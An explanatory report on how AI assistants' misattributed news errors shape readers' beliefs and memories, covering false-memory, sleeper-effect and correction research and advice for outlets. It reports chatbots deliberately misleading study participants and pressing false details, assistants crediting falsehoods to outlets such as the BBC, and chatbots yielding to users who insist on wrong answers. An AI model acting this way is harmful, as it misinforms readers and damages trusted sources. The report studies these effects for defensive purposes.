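In another experiment, with 80 people, repetition affected truth ratings more than the source did. Participants rated repeated headlines from made-up outlets as truer than new headlines from real ones. Some headlines came back with one word changed, so someone who had first read that Turkey produces 70% of the world's hazelnuts might now read that Italy does. These altered headlines received an average truth rating of 3.14, compared with 3.37 for new ones, and a real outlet's name did not shrink this gap.

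That could hurt a newspaper whose reporting an assistant has distorted, because a reader who sees the distorted version first may find the newspaper's accurate article less believable than if they had never asked the assistant. But the participants had read the first version only minutes earlier and knew little about the facts. Other research suggests that the effect is most likely when people read the two versions close together, so it might be much weaker for someone who reads the newspaper's article the next morning.

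### False memories after chatbot conversations

The experiment closest to misattribution tested whether people would credit an AI's false statements to an article they had read. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK (topics reported by Hedrih, 2026, in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Each person then either read an honest or a misleading AI summary of the article, discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or did neither. Finally, participants answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Five of those points were false ones that the misleading AI had used.

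Saying "yes" to one of the five was almost exactly the mistake an outlet should fear. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot made it most often. They also remembered the fewest true points and were less confident about them than people who had received honest information.

It is less clear whether a misleading summary has the same effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that it increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment, and could easily have missed a smaller one. This gap in the evidence matters because AI Overviews and phone notifications are more like summaries than conversations.

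Conversation may do more damage because people take part in it and the chatbot responds to them. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that supports this. Participants watched a video of a crime and then answered misleading questions, such as ones implying that a robber had a tattoo. The questions misled them in 21.6% of responses to a written survey, 26.8% of responses to a chatbot with a fixed script, and 36.4% of responses to a generative chatbot. The generative chatbot could react to what people said, and it kept pressing the false detail even when they expressed doubt. A week later its rate was still 36.8%, compared with 29.2% after a week in earlier research on misleading questions.

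Witnessing a filmed robbery is very different from reading about tariffs. The article experiment is a much better match, but it still differs from ordinary use in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The researchers told the chatbot to mislead people, so participants saw several planted errors in one conversation, whereas most AI answers in the EBU's study did not misstate the outlet's reporting. Participants were also tested immediately afterwards. After a longer delay, they would probably forget more about which points came from the AI, but they might forget the false points too.

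Participants had also read the original article, which few users of assistants do. They could therefore notice when the chatbot contradicted it, but they could also attach the false details to their real memories of the article. Someone who has seen only the answer has no such memories, and will credit the outlet only if they noticed its name or guess it afterwards. A useful follow-up study would add a group that reads only the misleading answer, with the outlet's name in it, and ask everyone a week later what the outlet had reported.

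### Recall after reading AI summaries

People may also remember less about an answer because they put less effort into getting it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes experiments comparing AI summaries with ordinary web links. In one, participants used either Google's search results or its AI Overview to prepare advice on leading a healthier life. Those who used AI summaries spent less time learning, put less thought into their advice and said they had learned fewer new things.

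In a further experiment, a chatbot gave real-time web links beside its answers, but people who had received a summary had little interest in exploring the sources, according to the researcher's account in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*. That fits the low click rates in Pew's browsing data. People who don't open the sources should also be less likely to remember the outlet, but the experiments measured what people felt they had learned and the quality of their advice, not whether they could name a source.

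In their master's thesis, *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, Profeti and Pinzauti (2026) tested memory more directly. Their 36 participants read short articles, some with an AI summary shown before, during or after reading. The summaries helped people recognise correct answers, especially when shown before the article, but didn't help them recall the material unaided.

The layout of the summary also seemed to matter. The odds of accepting a false answer were 5.93 times as high for readers of bullet-point summaries as for readers of single-paragraph summaries. If paragraph readers accepted 10% of false answers, bullet-point readers would accept about 40%. A study of 36 people can't estimate this ratio precisely, and the true difference may be much smaller. But assistants often answer in bullet points, and it would be cheap to repeat the test with news stories and ask which outlet reported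 each item.

Readers may also recognise a claim that they cannot recall. Months after reading ChatGPT's answer, the poultry keeper may remember nothing about bird flu in Shropshire when someone asks her. If she then sees the same claim on Facebook, she may recognise it, forget where she read it, and conclude that it came from the BBC.

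## Testing whether belief in the falsehood grows or fades

The poultry keeper may become more or less sure of the claim about Shropshire as the weeks pass, whether or not she remembers where she read it. Most persuasion fades, but since the 1940s psychologists have studied a possible exception called the *sleeper effect*, in which people resist a message at first and are persuaded by it later. It starts with a *discounting cue*, which is information that makes a message less believable, such as a warning or a distrusted source.

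Most readers trust the BBC, so its name on a false claim is an acceptance cue, and the research predicts that their belief in the claim will fade. The sleeper effect, in which belief grows over time, could matter for readers who doubt the answer because a machine wrote it or because a disclaimer follows it. Whether it does depends on conditions that psychologists took decades to identify.

### A wartime film and a class at Yale

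During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and two colleagues studied how US Army propaganda films affected soldiers. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes how they measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing a film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had watched it and soldiers who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. One of their explanations was that viewers had suspected the army's motives, but later remembered the film's message and not who had made it.

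But all the viewers saw a film from the same source, so the study couldn't show that distrust contributed to the delay. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, therefore varied the source. They gave students in a Yale history class four articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others saw it credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

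The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Immediately after reading, opinions had moved towards the article in a net 23% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. (The net figure subtracts cases that moved the other way.) Over the next four weeks, the figure for trusted sources fell by 10.7 points to about 12%, while the figure for distrusted sources rose by 7.4 points to about 14%, so the extra influence of a trusted source lasted a month at most.

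Students learned the articles' contents equally well whichever source they were attributed to, answering more than 80% of factual questions correctly on the day and about two-thirds a month later. They took in what the articles attributed to *Pravda* said but didn't accept it. Someone who dismisses an AI answer as unreliable may likewise remember what it said.

Hovland and Weiss also checked whether students had forgotten the distrusted sources. Four weeks later, 77% of those who had agreed with a distrusted source's position from the start could still name the source, as could 55% of those who hadn't. Forgetting therefore couldn't be the whole explanation. They proposed *dissociation* instead, in which people still know that *Pravda* published the article but no longer think of *Pravda* when they think about submarines.

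If dissociation is the cause, a reminder of the source should bring the doubt back. Herbert Kelman, one of Hovland's students, designed an experiment to test this, according to National Academies Press' *Carl Iver Hovland*, and the two published it in 1953. They reminded some participants of the source just before asking for their opinions a second time. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement with a distrusted source rose by 0.11 standard deviations among people who got no reminder and fell by 0.21 among those who did. Either change on its own could be due to chance, but both were in the direction Kelman and Hovland expected.

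When an assistant has misreported the news, reminding a reader of the source could weaken or strengthen her belief in the error. If the poultry keeper's neighbour says "I think that was on the BBC", he restores her reason to believe the claim, but if he says "Didn't you get that from ChatGPT?", he may restore a reason to doubt it.

### The failures of the 1970s

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, reported that about three-quarters of the recent survey textbooks on their own shelves presented the sleeper effect as established. They had planned to use the effect in a study of something else but couldn't produce it.

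Gillig and Greenwald ran seven experiments, with 656 people in all, to see whether agreement with a distrusted message rises over time. Participants watched videotaped arguments against penicillin or annual medical check-ups, or in favour of massive doses of vitamin C. In the early experiments the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. Later participants heard instead that the content wasn't necessarily factual. Agreement with the distrusted messages stayed flat over the next 10 to 14 days. The experiments had enough participants to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale with 95% probability, so they probably didn't miss a large effect.

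When they reread the earlier laboratory studies, they found that none had reported a statistically significant rise in agreement with a distrusted source. The wartime study had, but only on some of its opinion questions, with no rule for predicting which ones. Later researchers had usually found that the gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted sources closed, which can happen entirely because people come to agree less with what the trusted source told them.

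Psychologists now call this closing of the gap a *relative* sleeper effect. An *absolute* sleeper effect is a real rise in agreement among people who received a discounting cue, and it must exceed any rise among people who never saw the message. If an error in an AI answer has only a relative effect, doubtful readers are at or near their most misinformed on the day of the error. If the effect is absolute, their belief in the error rises later, so a survey that day underestimates the harm.

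A rise in belief can also be misleading. The vitamin C message backfired at first, leaving its audience less favourable to the idea than people who hadn't heard it. Their opinions then partly recovered, which could be mistaken for a sleeper effect on a graph.

Gillig and Greenwald accepted that people separate a message from its source over time, and that reminding them of the source makes it matter again. They pointed out that both could be true even if nobody's agreement with the message ever rose. They did not know where such a rise might be found, if it happened at all.

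### How researchers recovered the effect

In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues argued that most earlier experiments hadn't given the effect a fair chance. A delayed rise, they reasoned, requires four things:

- The message is persuasive by itself.
- The discounting cue cancels all of that persuasion at first.
- People later separate the cue from the message.
- They do so before the message has lost its own influence.

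Gruder and colleagues got their best results with a magazine article against the four-day working week, followed by a disclaimer saying it was false. Kumkale and Albarracín's figures for seven versions of Gruder's test fit the second condition well. Agreement later rose by 0.39 to 0.44 standard deviations in the three versions where the cue had removed nearly all the initial persuasion, and by 0 to 0.23 in the other four.

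Chance alone would produce part of that pattern, though. If a group's first score is too low by chance, the cue will seem to have cancelled the message, and the group's score will also seem to rise by the second test. Repeating the successful version gives better evidence, because the researchers choose it before they see any of the repeat's scores.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, found a sleeper effect after a long search. In their first 16 experiments, 478 people saw series of short messages on a computer and gave their opinions later in the same session. Of 26 tests for a sleeper effect, only five were statistically significant, and in four of those the discounting cue had come after the message. On average, agreement rose very slightly when the cue came after the message and didn't rise when it came before or with it.

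Their 17th experiment repeated Gruder's. Students read each paragraph of the article on the four-day week twice and underlined its main point. One group then read a note in which the magazine's editor reported that a comprehensive new study had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Another group read the same note before the article. Six weeks later, the researchers telephoned 294 of the 400 students under the pretence of a separate survey. Agreement had risen by 0.30 standard deviations among those who read the note last and fallen by 0.08 among those who read it first. It had fallen significantly among students who read the article without the note. Only 8.4% of those interviewed could say what was in the editor's note.

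The dissociation account doesn't easily explain why the order of the article and the note matters, because the link between a message and its source should weaken whichever comes first. Pratkanis and colleagues preferred an explanation they called *differential decay*, in which the article and the note are opposing messages whose effects wear off at different speeds. On this account, a person might remember the note but no longer be influenced by it. What people learn first tends to last longer, so a note at the end loses its influence before the article does. When the note comes first, readers are more likely to argue with the article as they read it and to store the two together.

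A calculation with invented numbers shows the result. Suppose that an article raises agreement by 10 points and that this effect halves every four weeks, while a warning lowers agreement by 10 points and its effect halves every week. After t weeks,

net change in agreement = 10 × (1/2)^(t/4) − 10 × (1/2)^t

The net change is zero at first, 0.7 points after a day and 4.7 points just before the end of the third week, then falls to 1.2 points after twelve weeks. Even a real sleeper effect would therefore be temporary, and researchers who followed people up after one day and again after three months could miss most of it. One of the computer experiments produced this kind of curve, with agreement rising at short delays and then falling.

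### What happens on average

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports to see how opinions usually change between a test soon after a message and a later one. The changes are in standard deviations:

| What people received | Average change over time | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| A message with an acceptance cue | −0.21 | 47 |
| A message with no cue | −0.11 | 17 |
| A message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | 72 |
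| No message | +0.08 | 13 |

People who had received a discounting cue came to agree slightly more, but so did people who had received no message. The average sleeper effect is therefore only relative, meaning that the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because trusted sources lost influence.

Discounting cues were also far from fully effective at the start. Immediately after seeing a message with such a cue, people agreed with the message 0.19 standard deviations more than people who hadn't seen it. So a reader who tells herself that ChatGPT makes things up may still be a little more inclined to keep her hens indoors.

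Agreement rose by more than average, about 0.25, when the cue came after the message and people had good reason or opportunity to think about the message. This was significantly more than the rise of 0.08 among people who saw no message. Kumkale and Albarracín used three signs of such thinking: researchers had repeated the message, the topic affected the participants personally, or the participants already knew something about it. The results were nearly the same for each sign. When the cue came first, agreement stayed roughly level whether or not these signs were present.

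Warnings that the message was false seemed to wear off more than distrust of its source. Agreement with the message later rose by 0.22 after disclaimers and by 0.02 after distrusted sources. But the disclaimers always came after the message, while most of the sources came before it. When researchers named the distrusted source after the message, the rise was 0.09, so the order explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all.

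Some users of assistants closely fit the conditions for an absolute effect. The poultry keeper asked about a topic that is relevant to her and that she knows something about. Apple now puts its notice about AI at the bottom of each news summary, where a discounting cue should lose its force soonest. But the messages in these experiments averaged about 510 words and usually contained several arguments. Pratkanis's students also had to underline the main points, and hardly anyone reads a phone notification that carefully.

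In the combined data, messages with an acceptance cue persuaded people no more than messages with no cue, which complicates the idea that an outlet's name makes a false claim more persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people consider a source credible unless they have reason not to. Nadarevic and colleagues, however, found that a well-known outlet's name made headlines more believable. Readers have little else to judge a headline by, whereas a long message contains arguments, so the name may matter most in the shortest AI answers.

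### When the trusted name outlasts the doubt

Readers can also trust a source but doubt its message because the arguments are weak. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, tested whether such messages become more persuasive once people forget how weak the arguments were.

In their first experiment, 215 students evaluated campaign advertisements for an invented student party. Some saw impressive candidates with weak policies, such as putting cameras in the registrar's office so students could check the queue from home. Others saw unimpressive candidates with good policies, such as higher pay for work-study students. Both combinations left people close to neutral. The researchers then asked half of each group about the candidates and the other half about the policies, and measured their attitudes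 again about 45 minutes later.

On a scale from −5 to +5, support for the party with impressive candidates but feeble policies rose by 0.40 points among students who had concentrated on the candidates and fell by 0.26 among those who had concentrated on the policies. Support for the other party rose by 0.55 among students who had concentrated on the policies and fell by 0.53 among those who had concentrated on the candidates. A second experiment, with 74 students, produced a similar result, and the students remembered more of whatever they had concentrated on.

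The delay was short in the earlier experiments, but the third lasted a week. Students in Turkey read weak arguments for their country joining the European Union, credited to a professor with strong credentials. Support rose by 0.44 points among students who had first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness. It barely changed among those who hadn't rated the professor or who had read nothing.

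This comes closer to misattribution than the classic experiments do, because the source is trusted and the content is poor. Suppose ChatGPT credits the BBC with an odd claim and gives a thin explanation for it. A reader might dismiss the claim, then a week later remember only that the BBC had reported something like it. Albarracín and colleagues regard sleeper effects as a special case of failed source monitoring, and here the failure would make the falsehood more believable. But the reader would need to have paid attention to the BBC's name, which many readers of AI answers probably don't do. The students were also judging a party or a policy, whereas someone who rejects a claim because she knows it is false has a better reason than weak arguments, and may remember that reason for longer.

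The same researchers reanalyzed the older data, comparing short descriptions of distrusted sources with long ones. Agreement rose by 0.13 standard deviations after short descriptions but did not rise after long ones. If an AI label makes readers doubtful, that doubt may fade sooner when the label is a small icon or a two-word credit than when it properly explains what the software did.

Other researchers now expect a source's influence to fade and design their experiments accordingly. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes an experiment with a 45-minute delay before the test, so that the immediate effects of a source's credibility would disappear.

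### Warnings that wear off

Social media companies have put warnings, or discounting cues, on false news for years. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested how long the effect of such warnings lasts. They showed Americans 15 headlines with photographs, laid out like social media posts. Twelve headlines were true, and the researchers had made up the other three. One invented headline was about leaked documents supposedly showing that the e-cigarette company Juul had sought teenagers for focus groups.

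All participants received warnings about the false headlines, but at different times. Some had to click through a warning before they could see the headline. Others saw the warning in a box under the headline. A third group rated the headline's accuracy first and learned on the next page that it was "entirely made up and false". Two weeks later, the 418 people who completed both sessions rated the headlines again, this time without warnings.

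The warning before the headline worked at first, though in most respects not significantly better than the box underneath. After two weeks, people in all three groups again believed headlines they had once known to be false, especially those that suited their politics. Putting the warning first brought some small longer-term improvements but didn't prevent this. The older research on the order of cues would suggest a more hopeful result.

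This may not be a pure sleeper effect, because participants saw the same headlines twice, and repetition alone makes a claim seem truer. Grady and colleagues had no group that never received a warning, so they couldn't separate the effect of the warning fading from that of the headline becoming more familiar. Readers will often experience both. The poultry keeper may see a disclaimer under ChatGPT's answer, then see the claim again without one when a friend repeats it on Facebook.

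Other research also suggests that warnings and corrections weaken more often than they backfire. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports that corrections became less effective after a week but did not make people rely more on the misinformation. Repeating a warning may help. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes research in which people received an advance warning about misleading claims on climate science and saw such claims up to 30 days later. Some of them received the warning again after about ten days. An assistant's disclaimer appears with every answer, which should help readers remember it. But the same general notice accompanies both true and false answers, and readers may stop noticing it.

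### Whether a machine byline makes readers doubt

All of this assumes that knowing an answer came from AI makes people doubt it at first. The evidence is mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy messages that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed the label, yet the messages changed their support for the policies about as much as they changed other participants' support. If a label doesn't reduce a message's effect at first, there is no lost effect to recover later.

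A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), reports mixed results on how people respond to AI sources. In one experiment, people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people considered the source less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In a third, people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know the source.

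News may be more sensitive to labels than argument is. Wang and colleagues' ChatGPT label made an article seem less accurate, but the drop was small and fell far short of Gruder's condition that the cue cancel all of the message's initial influence. Chatbot users also know a machine is involved before they read the message, and the older experiments found no rise in belief over time when the cue came first. A rise is more likely in readers who discover the machine's involvement only afterwards, perhaps by noticing the footer on a phone alert.

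Without a deliberate discounting cue, persuasion by AI seems to fade as persuasion usually does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points on average. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that chance could explain. The study tested attempts to change attitudes in live conversations rather than false news reports, but it is recent, and the AI's effect might have been expected to last if any did.

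### Predictions for different readers

Together, these studies suggest that belief in the same false answer changes differently over time for different readers. The figures come from the older experiments and are changes measured in standard deviations, so they indicate the direction of change better than its size.

| The reader's first reaction | Likely change over the following weeks | Closest evidence |
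|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim because she trusts the outlet | Belief fades | Acceptance cues: −0.21 |
| Notices neither the outlet nor the assistant | Belief fades, perhaps more slowly | No cue: −0.11 |
| Doubts it from the start because a machine is answering | Little change | Cue before the message: −0.06 to +0.02 |
| Takes it in, then doubts it because of a label or disclaimer | Belief may rise for a few weeks, if she read closely and the doubt was strong | Cue after the message, with close attention: about +0.25 |
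| Doubts it because she distrusts the outlet | Little change | Distrusted sources: +0.02 |
| Trusts the outlet but finds the claim poorly supported | Belief may rise, if she concentrated on the outlet | The three experiments by Albarracín and colleagues |

Most people who believe a misattributed claim probably belong in the first two rows, so belief in the falsehood should usually fade, but not necessarily disappear. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, people who had received a message still agreed with it more at the later test than people who hadn't, regardless of the cue that came with it. An initially convinced reader whose belief falls by a fifth of a standard deviation may also remain more misinformed than a doubter whose belief has risen.

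An answer that contains both kinds of cue is the hardest case to predict. ChatGPT's involvement may make a reader wary while the BBC's name reassures her, and none of these experiments paired a distrusted messenger with a trusted original source. If she forgets that the claim came through ChatGPT but still remembers the BBC, her belief in it could grow. However, the Reuters Institute found that people remember the platform better than the outlet. This suggests she is more likely to remember ChatGPT than the BBC, in which case her doubt might last longer than her trust.

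Applying these experiments to news is also a stretch. Of the data sets that Kumkale and Albarracín combined, 56% measured attitudes and 44% measured beliefs, and the choice made no detectable difference. But many of the topics were matters of debate, such as the four-day week or the value of annual check-ups, whereas whether Shropshire has ordered farmers to keep their hens indoors is a matter of fact. After the cue has faded, the reader may have no arguments to remember, only the claim itself, and can look it up or find out from a neighbour. News claims also go out of date, and the bird flu outbreak might be over by the time a sleeper effect reached its peak.

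A direct test would give people the same distorted answer citing the outlet, and vary whether a notice about AI came before it, after it or not at all. Another group would read nothing on the subject, because without them a general drift in opinion could be mistaken for a sleeper effect. Participants would rate how likely the claim was to be true, once immediately and again about three weeks later. Some should give only the second rating, in case giving the first makes people stick to it. Gillig and Greenwald took that precaution in two of their experiments and found that it made little difference.

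Such a test needs far more people than most of the older studies had. The rise to look for is the difference between the 0.25 found under favourable conditions and the 0.08 found among people who saw no message, or 0.17 standard deviations. In the older studies the correlation between people's earlier and later answers averaged 0.42, which makes the change in a person's answers slightly more variable than the answers themselves. The usual formula, with that adjustment, gives

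n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1 − 0.42) / 0.17²

or about 630 people per group. The median group that received a discounting cue in the studies Kumkale and Albarracín collected had 27.

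## Correcting the falsehood after people have read it

A correction should help readers more than a disclaimer that an answer may be wrong, because a correction identifies the particular claim that is false. But false information often keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have read and understood a correction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

### The warehouse fire

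In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 81 University of Michigan students a series of short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire. Their 1994 journal article on this research helped make the story a standard test.

Most of the students read that a closet in the warehouse held carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders. Some later learned that this was a mistake and the closet was empty. Others learned this and also read about petrol-soaked rags, which pointed to arson. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and a scorer counted the answers that fitted the theory of carelessly stored paint and gas.

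| What the students read | Average number of answers fitting the paint-and-gas theory |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| An empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who received it could recall it. It worked much better when it came with another cause for the fire. But even the students given another cause mentioned the paint or gas directly about three times each, while students who had never read about them hardly mentioned them.

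The false detail influenced students' answers because it explained something. In another experiment, some students read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most remembered this, but they gave an average of 1.13 answers that fitted the theory, compared with 3.40 among students who had read about the closet and then the correction.

Some of an assistant's errors should therefore be harder to correct than others. A reader who thinks NATO has 30 members can replace 30 with 32. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes a Copilot answer implying that Elon Musk had resigned as an adviser to Donald Trump because of the reaction to his alleged Nazi salute. There was no evidence for that. But if an editor only denies it, readers will still want to know why Musk left, and Copilot's explanation is the only one they have.

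### How much influence remains

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, agree that corrections help but disagree widely about how much the falsehood still influences people afterwards. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of only about 0.1 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.05), barely distinguishable from zero. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples and found a large remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, roughly a third of the false information's original effect of 2.41 to 3.08.

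Effects that big are possible because people know nothing else about an invented warehouse. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found that corrections had a much stronger effect on belief in misinformation that researchers had made up (a correlation of 0.48, or about 1.1 standard deviations) than on belief in real-world misinformation (0.14, or about 0.3 standard deviations). An assistant's error is real-world misinformation, but it may be easier to correct than most, because a reader who saw the claim an hour ago and has no stake in it is in much the same position as the students in Michigan.

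Corrections reduce belief in scientific misinformation, though some belief remains. Chan and Albarracín concluded in a 2023 meta-analysis that corrections were, on average, unsuccessful, but they had averaged two different measures, counting the belief that corrections removed as positive and the belief that survived as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five the dieter still wanted to lose, which would suggest that the diet had done nothing. When he separated the two measures, corrections had reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations and 0.39 remained. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

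In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) answered that they had never claimed corrections had no effect, and put the effect at 0.39. They also noticed that researchers who study corrections seem to leave failed ones unpublished, while those who study the persistence of false beliefs seem to leave out cases where little persisted. This may help explain why estimates vary so much.

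Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when people had credited the falsehood to a credible source, when they had encountered it several times, and when the correction came after a delay. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood. An AI error misattributed to a news outlet often carries a credible name, and the outlet may take days to learn of it. The outlet's correction also lacks the advantage of coming from the source of the falsehood, which is the assistant, except perhaps among readers who think the outlet made the mistake.

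### Two explanations and a test

Psychologists have two main explanations for the continued influence effect. According to the *model-updating* account, people build a mental picture of an event as they read, and don't completely revise it when a correction arrives. Without the paint and gas, the fire has no explanation, so readers keep some of the old picture. According to the *retrieval-failure* account, people store both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while the correction takes effort to recall.

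Both accounts have some support. Corrections work better when they supply another cause, as the first predicts, and falsehoods have more influence when they are familiar, as the second predicts. Students in the warehouse experiment recalled the correction well, which seems to count against the second account, but they may have remembered it only when asked about it.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the first account more directly. They had 435 young adults in the UK read an invented news report about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. In the report, one man accused a pharmaceutical company of dumping toxic waste. Another later said there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory complied with all standards.

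Each man was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of getting things wrong. Half the participants learned this just before they read his statement. The others saw only his name at first and learned his background after answering nine questions about how they understood the situation. After 45 minutes of other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, everyone rated how much they agreed with the original accusation and with conclusions that followed from it.

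Among participants who learned about the sources first, agreement was about 0.7 standard deviations higher when the journalist made the accusation than when the blogger did, and about 0.6 lower when the journalist made the correction. The corrector's credibility therefore mattered about as much as the accuser's. Among participants who learned about the sources afterwards, neither man's credibility made a detectable difference.

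This is good evidence for the model-updating account. If the effect were only a failure of retrieval, credibility should have mattered in both groups, because everyone knew who the sources were well before the final ratings. Participants' answers to the nine questions also predicted how much they later agreed with the accusation. But among those who learned about the sources first, what they thought before the correction still affected their final ratings about as strongly as what they thought after it.

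Participants who knew only the accuser's name accepted the accusation as readily as those who knew he was a reliable journalist. An answer that names no outlet may therefore also be quite persuasive.

The experiment used only one story, and every participant read both the accusation and the correction, so it can't show how much the accusation still influenced them compared with people who never read it. Before learning about the sources, the late group had also spent time working out what had happened, which few readers of AI answers do.

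If the result carries over to AI answers, a trusted outlet's name should affect readers most when it comes before they have formed a picture of the event, as in an answer that begins "According to the BBC". A disclaimer at the bottom may do little to change that picture once readers have formed it. This is an inference, because Hey and colleagues tested descriptions of individual reporters rather than outlets' names or AI disclaimers. A disclaimer that appears a second after the claim may also still be early enough for some readers, but moving it to the top would take almost no effort.

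### A correction that reached everyone

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from researchers who had to correct misinformation they had created. In May 2020, Greene and Murphy showed readers of an Irish news site four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones, one of which claimed that coffee drinkers had milder symptoms. At the end of the session, they showed readers the two false stories again, explained that they had made them up, and gave the true facts. A week later, 1,547 people completed a follow-up.

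Greene and Murphy (2023) report in *Debriefing works* that average belief in the invented stories fell from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 after the correction. The rate at which people claimed to remember the invented events from the news fell from 12% to about 7%. The researchers corrected everyone because they didn't want to leave people misinformed during a pandemic, so forgetting may account for part of the change. Belief was also lower for invented stories that people first saw at the follow-up, presumably because they now expected some of the stories to be fake.

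A better comparison is between old and new stories at the follow-up. People gave an average rating of 18.9 to stories they had seen before and knew to be false, and 22.1 to invented stories that were new to them. Repetition usually makes a claim seem truer, so the correction seems to have more than cancelled that effect.

However, many people still remembered stories they no longer believed. After a second correction at the end of the follow-up, about 25% said they remembered but no longer believed a story linking Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing personal data. Another 12% remembered the story and still believed it.

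If the poultry keeper learns that the claim about Shropshire was false but still remembers it as a BBC report, she may blame the BBC. An outlet therefore needs to tell readers both that the claim is false and that it came from an AI assistant.

### What an outlet can do

An outlet that discovers a false claim under its name can take four steps:

1. Save the whole answer with its links, the exact question, any earlier messages in the chat, the date and time, and the name and version of the product. Save the cited article as well, in case it changes.
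2. Report the error to the AI company, quoting the false sentence beside the passage it misstates.
3. Publish a correction that gives the true account and names the assistant that made the error.
4. Ask the original question again over the following days to see whether the answer has changed.

A record of the assistant's false answer matters because the next person who asks may get a correct one, and a reader's screenshot is hard to verify, as the BBC found with the "Netanyahu arrested" alert. If the AI company doesn't respond to a complaint, the record could also support a request for a court order.

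A correction for the Shropshire error might read: "BBC News: Poultry keepers in Shropshire did not have to keep their birds indoors. The county was in an avian influenza prevention zone, like the rest of Great Britain, but had no order to house birds. ChatGPT wrongly credited the claim of a housing order to a BBC article that did not contain it." The second sentence gives readers a true account to replace the false claim, as the petrol-soaked rags did in the warehouse story. The BBC's name comes first because a corrector's credibility mattered only to readers who knew about it in advance.

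Naming ChatGPT as the source of the error probably won't help readers discard the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, presented the warehouse story to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. A correction reduced the number of answers that relied on the false detail, but it worked no better when it explained that the falsehood began as a lie or an honest mistake. A second experiment, using a story about a van crash, had the same result. The reason to name ChatGPT is to protect the BBC from blame, a plausible but untested benefit.

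*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found that the format of a correction made little difference. The label may matter more, since *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that corrections of scientific claims were more effective when they were labeled "fact-check". People also believed a correction more when they saw the person making it as expert and honest.

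The correction's headline should give the true fact instead of repeating the false one. Otherwise, assistants may cite the correction in support of the falsehood, as several did with the Snopes article about the oil tanker. A note at the top of the original article may also help, because the assistant has already found that page.

Some people will first hear the false claim from a published correction. Earlier research on standalone corrections suggests that this is unlikely to make them rely on the claim more. But if only one reader is known to have seen the assistant's answer, a personal reply is probably enough.

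If an editor tells a chatbot that it is wrong, an apology and a corrected answer show little about what other people will see. Chatbots also give way to users who are mistaken. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two AI models answered questions with all the evidence they needed. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for Nemotron and by 13 for gpt-oss. As a last step, the editor should therefore start a new chat and ask again in the original wording.

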